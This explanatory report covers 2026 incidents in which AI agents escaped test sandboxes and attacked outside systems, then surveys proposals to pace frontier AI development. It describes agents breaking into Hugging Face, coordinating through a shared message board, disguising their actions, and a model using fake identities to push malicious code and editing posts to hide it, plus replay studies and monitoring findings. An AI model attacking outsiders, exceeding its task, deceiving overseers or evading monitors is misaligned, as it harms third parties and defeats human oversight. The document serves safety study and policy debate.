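The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and into one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

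Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because it had no permission to harm an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped took this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

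That percentage does not apply to OpenAI's agents in general, because most of the tens of thousands the company had launched never used the board. The ones that found it had usually been stuck on an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat.

OpenAI had some warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission during training. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

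OpenAI later measured how often its model would attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning but had not used them on this test. It found that the monitors' current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

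Wijk and colleagues did not check those two findings. They spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week in July. They gave the company the right to remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. They also had to rely on records the agents had tried to falsify. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale.

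### The UK institute's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, with seven models, in which AISI asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which was its normal practice. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction.

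In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created several fake people to press the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages to real people, some with malicious files. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

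The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had already gone on for up to three days. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

Errors in the test explain part of the behaviour. In some runs, AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not succeed within the limits of the task. In other runs, the agent had all the information it needed and still attacked outsiders.

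### What the replays found

During the original run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested whether this was an honest mistake. They returned to the point just before the model submitted its code and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

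After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. After all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit prohibition worked much better than evidence about the victim, but a 12 percent failure rate is still far too high for an agent with internet access.

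The model's justifications were often poor. For instance, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid reason Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and think the model was probably biased towards finishing its task, but they had too little information about its training to be sure.

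Six of the seven models in this part of the study, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The result depends partly on the wording of the question: when the group simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in only three models.

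The group also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios, each with a permitted target and some outsiders the model was not supposed to touch.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
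| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |

GPT-6 Astra's attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people, because the model usually stated that the results it saw were fake. The low rates for Anthropic's later models may understate the risk. Those models suspected that the exercise was an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

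GPT-5.5's score of zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because when the model held back, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles rather than harm to anyone. A more capable model with the same priorities might get past those obstacles.

### Misaligned agents or leaky sandboxes

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He is worried about what the same behaviour would do in a more capable system. His argument has three steps:

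1. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and sacrificed their own chances of success for the group.
2. Their limited abilities kept the damage small.
3. Those abilities are growing quickly, so a later group that is just as misaligned could cause a catastrophe.

In September 2026 he wrote that he feared such a group could, within six to 12 months, take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also said the problem was not confined to OpenAI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems after a contractor's error connected a test to the internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents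 across all the major AI companies.

LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents, which he called "totally preventable" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He thought many AI laboratories knew too little about computer security. In his view, the agents had done just what people asked of them, but the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

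The evidence supports LeCun on prevention. OpenAI missed a warning in May and left its monitors off, and AISI connected agents trained in hacking to the open internet without watching them as they worked. His account of the agents' conduct is much weaker, because a leak explains how OpenAI's agents were able to attack Hugging Face but not why they did. OpenAI had asked them to exploit particular programs, and at least one agent noted in its reasoning that this did not include Hugging Face.

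LeCun could mean that the agents did what their training had rewarded. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training then reinforced them. But Wiener described this problem of systems doing what earns a reward instead of what people want in 1960. If so, LeCun agrees with Amodei about the cause but disagrees about how easily people can contain the problem.

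To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the model and its surroundings independently. If the surroundings were the main problem, the same model should stop attacking once it had accurate information and clear limits. AISI's replays come close to this test. Accurate information made no difference to Mythos 5, which is strong evidence that the model is misaligned. Clear limits did make a large difference, as did ChatGPT's normal instructions and software in OpenAI's experiment, so the effect of misalignment on behaviour still depends on the surroundings.

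Amodei's third step depends on whether models stay equally misaligned as they become more capable. In AISI's scenarios, the attack rate rose with each of the three OpenAI models, but fell almost to zero in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5. Better training may have caused that fall, in which case greater capability doesn't have to bring more danger, but if the later models behaved well because they suspected a test, Amodei's fear is much better founded. It would be useful to test these models in a simulation they couldn't tell from ordinary work, though AISI is still trying to make its simulations that realistic.

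The replays took place in simulations, so they do not show whether a well-built sandbox could hold stronger models. The OpenAI incident is more informative. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, and they got out again after the company rebuilt the affected service. That service was connected to the internet, which a stricter design would have avoided. The incident is evidence that a reasonable effort at containment can fail, but not that every design will. It gives little support to Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months, which is his own judgement about how fast capabilities will grow.

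### What a rule on release would have missed

Requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented either incident. OpenAI never planned to release its research model, so it would not have applied for a licence.

Mythos 5 is a more complicated case. Anthropic already offered it to selected organisations, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, so a release rule could have applied to the model. But the rule would not have controlled a government body's separate test with the filters turned off. It might even lead to more such incidents, because a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to sell will want its most dangerous abilities tested first.

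Some rules that apply before release have the same gap. SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would have required an assessment before a developer used a model internally, but not before it evaluated the model, and OpenAI's agents did their damage during an evaluation. The bill's earlier duties, such as being able to shut a model down, would still have applied. Under California's current law, the attack was not a reportable loss of control because it injured nobody, but the agents' attempts to disguise their actions might count separately as deception.

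A rule aimed at these incidents would have to apply as soon as a company lets a model run code or use other tools. For OpenAI's research models, that was during training, months before the attack. The rule would have to bind testers as well as developers, because UK AISI and Anthropic's contractor both made mistakes that a duty on Anthropic alone would not have covered. AISI concluded that harm can come from agents in internal research or with privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models.

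Release rules still matter for harms such as wrong drug doses, which reach patients only after a hospital has the product. But they were never a good way to protect Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in this test and could not refuse the risk.

### Whether containment and liability would have been enough

The case for acting before release does not by itself justify developing AI more slowly. Someone who agrees with LeCun can accept that a rule should cover testing but say that it only needs to require competent security. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is introducing monitors that can block an agent while it works. It also checks that agents can solve their tasks by permitted means. OpenAI requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning when they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, its staff must stop the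 activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

These measures would probably have stopped both attacks. An agent without internet access cannot write to a software maintainer, and OpenAI's monitor would have given the company's staff a day to act.

Liability could give companies a reason to keep such measures in place. Liability suits the OpenAI case well, because the victims are identifiable and OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible. A court would find the UK case harder, because Anthropic built the model and AISI chose the conditions. The Record reports that the disclosures raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment across the industry.

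The weakness of ordinary liability is that a company pays only for the damage an incident did, even if it could have done far more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an escape usually costs outsiders $1 million, but one in 10,000 causes an additional $100 billion of damage. The average harm is then $11 million per escape. If the company can pay no more than about $10 billion, it expects to pay only about $2 million per escape, so it has a reason to spend too little on prevention. Compulsory insurance or fines for unsafe testing could narrow the gap between the expected harm and what the company expects to pay. A containment standard would not depend on the company's ability to pay, but somebody would have to inspect the test systems.

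Monitors may also become less reliable. OpenAI's monitors would have caught its agents, which often wrote openly about what they were doing. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Strict containment can also slow development. OpenAI says its security work after the incident, which included pausing some training, came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research. If the new sandboxes hold, the company can return to its former speed. But if each generation of models can escape the sandbox built for the previous one, developers will have to stop and rebuild the sandbox before each new model, so they can safely advance only as fast as their security teams can work.

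## July to December 2026: proposals to slow the frontier

OpenAI's security repairs after the Hugging Face attack slowed its research as a side effect. In July 2026, people at the leading AI companies began asking for ways to slow development on purpose, and by December two of those companies had tried some of these methods.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By the next day there were 1,224, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders,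 and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could predict how much this would speed up progress. They concluded that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, but they wanted Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

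Someone who thought AI was developing at the right speed could therefore sign. This probably helped the letter attract so many signatures, but it also means they don't show how many employees wanted a slowdown in 2026. The 2023 pause letter, by contrast, called for a definite halt, which many of its signatories didn't want.

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, explained the difference between pausing and pacing by comparing AI development to a car. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn it off. Mowshowitz quotes this comparison in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and adds that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to. He thinks the opponents don't expect such a large acceleration.

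Some evidence suggested that progress was already speeding up. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

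OpenAI's figure measures effort, and an agent can spend a workday on an experiment that produces no new knowledge. METR's estimate is more relevant, but it covers only one company and the kind of task at which AI improves most easily. Models did poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, so people were probably still supplying many of the important ideas.

### Why Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 and wants to slow down now

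In September, Amodei went further than the letter and argued that companies should begin to slow down. The Hugging Face attack was one of his two reasons. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reached a similar conclusion. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

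In the same essay, Amodei explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Extra time reduces the risk only if researchers can use it to learn something.
2. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, and could not deceive, cheat or attack computers to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.
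3. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.
4. AI's growing role in AI research could make capabilities outrun people's ability to understand and control them.
5. Developers should therefore slow down now. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This is a good argument about alignment research. Katja Grace made a similar point in 2022, when she considered whether a limited ability to slow down might be worth saving until dangerous systems existed. But the 2023 letter also asked for time to write rules and set up regulators, which didn't require a deceptive model. Amodei himself now lists more time for public debate as a benefit of pacing, and a pause in 2023 would have provided some of that too.

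Amodei still rejects a pause. In November, he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever lost that belief.

The first two reasons also count against pacing, though less heavily, because any slowdown gives rivals a chance to catch up and delays medical advances. The medical delay is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His third reason separates him from people who want a halt. Pacing can provide enough time if a year or two of careful work would make advanced AI safe, but not if the work will take decades.

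Amodei also thinks Anthropic can do more good by staying near the front. He asks recruits who joined because of one of the company's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still far too low. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

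In practice, pacing AI development may differ little from pausing it. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. If safety research stalled, a government that used this power strictly would impose an indefinite pause.

### A wait before a new model helps to build the next

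Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a developer finishes a much more capable model. During that time, nobody could use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The wait is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, which would go on without people intervening in it or understanding it.

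Northfield's staff could continue their research during the wait with the model they had before Heron. Suppose that with the old model they work at a fraction *r* of the speed they would reach with Heron. In a wait of *W* days, they would do work that would take *rW* days with Heron, so they would lose *W*(1 − *r*) days.

| Research speed with the old model, compared with the new one | Time lost in a 14-day wait | Time lost in a 60-day wait | Time lost in a 90-day wait |
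|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 70% | 4.2 days | 18 days | 27 days |
| 50% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10% | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would slow research only a little while each model is only slightly better at research than the last. The slowdown would be much larger if a new model made research ten times faster, which is when people would most want a delay. The lost progress would also add up over successive models.

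A wait slows research and also gives testers time to find out whether Heron cheats or hides its actions before it has any influence over its successor. A 60-day wait is much better for that testing than a 14-day one.

The rule would need to define "a much more capable model". Otherwise Northfield could make many small improvements and claim that none was large enough to start a new wait. The rule would also have to cover customers, because if Northfield sold Heron during the waiting period, a rival's researchers could use it while Northfield's own could not. And somebody would have to check what Heron was doing, since an experiment meant to make a model safer can also make it more capable.

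### A cap on computing power for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. They work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Their plan depends on audited disclosure, which would work in four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip time used and details such as the user and the model.
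2. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities. The company converts the time on different chips into a common unit.
3. The company publishes the share of computing power that goes to each purpose.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an imaginary company before and after it moves computing power away from capabilities research. The percentages are rounded.

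| Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company might accept this more readily than a shutdown, because it would keep its chips and could earn more from them. But it would be hard to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any job that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit they have no crisp definition. If Northfield trained Heron to follow instructions more exactly, for example, Heron would become both safer and a better product. Under a strict definition, the cap would hold back some useful safety work, but a loose one would let Northfield relabel much of its ordinary research as safety.

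A percentage cap also allows more capabilities research as a company buys more chips. If Northfield cut this research from 64 to 15 percent of its computing power but doubled its total computing power every year, the research would be using as much computing power as before in a little over two years. Regulators could lower the percentage over time or limit the absolute amount of computing power used for capabilities research.

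Larsen and Dean argue that nearly every kind of pacing would benefit strongly from audited disclosure, which they consider necessary for limits on computing power and highly desirable for the other kinds. A company can slow down by using fewer inputs, such as chips or labour, or by adopting safeguards that make those inputs less efficient. In either case, it could ignore the restriction on some of its chips and hide or misreport how it used them. Disclosure would also help in Grace's games, where each player wants to do whatever the other does, because a company can match a rival's restraint only if it can see that restraint.

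### Delayed training and safety cases

A company can also postpone a training run, as Anthropic did in November. A postponement is easy to announce and, for the largest runs, fairly easy to check. It may not delay capabilities by much, because staff can continue smaller experiments and use what they learn when the run begins. Critics of the pause proposed in 2023 described a larger version of this effect, called an overhang.

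Other proposals make progress depend on evidence. OpenAI aspires to have a safety case for each frontier reinforcement learning run before it continues. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and investigations of past incidents. Before a run could continue, Northfield might have to convince reviewers that Heron's sandbox had withstood serious attempts to break out of it, that monitors would notice an escape in time for someone to stop it, and that engineers had found the cause of an earlier incident.

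This would slow development only when safety had fallen behind, which is what Amodei says he wants. But somebody has to judge the evidence, which is harder when models can recognise tests. A company that reviews its own safety case also has a strong reason to accept it. Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He nevertheless wants governments to have the power to block training, because he thinks trusting the companies would be worse.

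His group prefers a compute cap for now. A cap works even if nobody can tell how dangerous the next model is, but for the same reason it slows harmless research too.

### How long the delays might be

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much several of these measures would slow AI development. Full automation of AI research here means that an AI can do the research as well as the best human researchers.

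| Measure | Assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in the models | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | Applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay in pre-training | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
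| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself |

The estimates for the waits and the training delay are medians, so the group thinks a longer delay is as likely as a shorter one. Lifland says there is a wide range around the estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait. They assume that the wait would cover every small improvement, which he calls generous, so the real delay could be shorter. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of postponing pre-training. Larsen and Dean call their figure for the cap a rough estimate, and say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

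Every row depends on the group's uncertain assumption that AI will come to do AI research and then speed it up enormously. If progress depends more on ideas that AI can't supply, as Marcus and LeCun would expect, a wait would cause less delay, because going two months without a new model would hardly slow research. A cap on computing power might still slow it, since human researchers also need chips for their experiments.

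The estimates for the measures differ enough to be informative even if each is off by a factor of two or three. A cap reduces an important input every day, while a wait only keeps the newest model out of research part of the time. Only the cap comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

Amodei called the six-week training delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by less than three days. Both can be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still barely change when somebody builds a dangerous system.

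### What OpenAI and Anthropic tried

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold (Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*). Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face attack and because of evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's policy committed it to pause at that threshold while it worked out better safeguards.

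The pause shows that a company can keep such a promise even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage, but the interruption was short. Axios reported that OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

OpenAI's new monitoring may have a more lasting effect. According to Deutscher, it uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI would therefore get about a sixth less of that work done. Larsen and Dean describe this kind of slowdown, in which a safeguard makes an input less efficient.

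The September pause was broader. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that its repairs worked and finished further attempts to break them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and would start a new run with better alignment.

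OpenAI came close to making progress conditional on a safety case when it stopped and named its conditions for restarting. But it chose those conditions itself and would also decide whether it had met them. A company under more commercial pressure could have chosen easier ones.

Anthropic's measures, announced on 30 November, did not follow a particular incident. It postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

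Other parts of the announcement may matter more than the training delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had already moved dozens. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that the company had held back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited one model's internal use until it could do more tests. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Lifland's estimate of two to three days covers only the postponed run, not any effect of moving staff.

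Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently did not expect six weeks to ruin the company.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI's intelligence should exceed people's. The limits would change over time. They would be harder to enforce than a waiting period because there is no agreed way to measure how far a model's intelligence exceeds people's.

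### Whether the measures are too weak

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants the car to stop. After Amodei's September essay, he wrote that Amodei was offering to slow down to 50, but after the November essay he changed the figure to 85.

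Häggström supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. The waits would then gain 84 days. He admits that six generations may be far too many. His calculation is also generous to Amodei because researchers would keep working with the older models during the waits. Lifland's estimates of two and four weeks allow for this, and they strengthen Häggström's complaint.

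Amodei would like a wait of 60 to 90 days but has not adopted one unilaterally. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should wait regardless of what its competitors do. He supports a policy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, have defended it against the blogger Scott Alexander.

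Amodei's remark suggests that competitors are at most a few months behind Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped alone, they would catch up within that time, so stopping might directly gain no more than Häggström's 84 days. The case for SURA therefore depends mainly on raising awareness. A company that gave up billions of dollars because it feared its own product might persuade governments to act, but it would also lose most of its influence over how its competitors build AI. Nobody has tried this, so there is little evidence about which effect would be larger.

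Lifland thinks the world needs many years, because even with AI's help, researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, perhaps along the lines of the MIRI agreement. He still thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice. A company that has tried a short wait will know how to keep a model out of its research systems and will have found some of the loopholes.

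Each side's argument depends on how hard alignment is. If most of the danger comes from badly designed sandboxes and missing monitors, a few months could be enough to fix those problems. If nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, Larsen and Dean are probably right that their one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and should be used to set up something more durable.

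### Whether the companies are serving themselves

Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". LeCun had made the same accusation against other AI companies in 2023. The reasoning is that expensive rules are hardest on small competitors. Critics also suspect that warnings about AI's dangers are a way to advertise its power.

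O'Callahan, who signed the employees' letter, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories really believed what they wrote. He may be right about his colleagues, but sincere people can still support rules that happen to protect their employers.

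The proposed measures would burden different companies. A wait before using a much more capable model would restrict companies at the frontier and give those behind them time to catch up. A start-up that builds products on other companies' models would hardly notice it. Mandatory tests and audits are more open to the charge of favouring large companies, because they can cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, though an exemption for small developers would help.

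In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than a federal one, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection through regulation would usually ask for the opposite on both points.

Another danger is that the large companies would slow down together for their own benefit. Training frontier models is extremely expensive, so they could all save money by agreeing to do it less often, much as cartel members profit by agreeing to produce less. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

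This is one reason the employees appealed to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many AI developers now think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that any company slowing down alone would lose too much ground to its competitors. Companies that agree on limits among themselves may break competition law. A legal requirement would solve both problems within the United States and let officials check that the companies used the time for safety work.

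### Whether slowing down makes sense without China

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, a 60 to 90 day wait, which would delay American companies by 3.5 to 5 months, would use up about 30 to 80 percent of that lead. A cap that delayed American companies by a year would use up all of it.

The real loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and published methods, and slower American progress would give them less to copy. But the lead is still shorter than the many years Lifland thinks are necessary, so anyone who agrees with him about alignment needs China's cooperation.

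According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to maintain export controls and supports three bills, including one on chip security. His position is consistent for delays of a few months but weaker for the year or two he hopes for, which would need a longer lead or an agreement.

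Lifland would use an American pause to show China that the United States was serious, risking part of the lead for a chance at an agreement. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, whereas the employees' letter asked for an international effort.

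China's government has endorsed human control of AI in general terms. In October 2023 it said in its Global AI Governance Initiative that AI should always remain under human control, and in November 2024 the Chinese and American presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement limits how fast anyone develops AI.

In September 2026, during a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline could help if AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, since officials could quickly learn that the attack was an accident. But it depends on each government choosing to report. An agreement on pacing would need much more, because each country would have to know how the other's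 companies were using their chips. American companies have not yet adopted the audited disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose, and persuading either government to admit the other's auditors to its data centres would be harder still.

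## 2026: how the doubters answered the call to slow down

Most supporters of slowing AI development expected AI to outperform people at nearly everything within a few years. Researchers who doubted this had less reason to support a slowdown, and in 2026 the doubters disagreed about what to do. Gary Marcus called for a boycott and a pause. Yann LeCun opposed any slowdown. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wanted governments to strengthen society's defences and avoid most restrictions on what AI companies can release.

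### Marcus's call for a boycott

In early September, Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years above 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

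Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, treated such statements as an admission. He argued that the companies were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan to reduce the risk. He therefore called for people to boycott generative AI until the companies reformed.

He does not share Hubinger's fear of extinction. Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the Times Literary Supplement in 2025, he argued that humans are too resilient, too scattered and too genetically diverse for machines to wipe them out. If machines tried to take over, people would fight back and might take casualties, but some would survive. He does expect catastrophe from AI-generated pathogens, attacks on critical infrastructure, or wars that disinformation starts or makes worse. He writes that "my p(doom)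 is low; my p(dystopia) is high", using researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity, p(doom).

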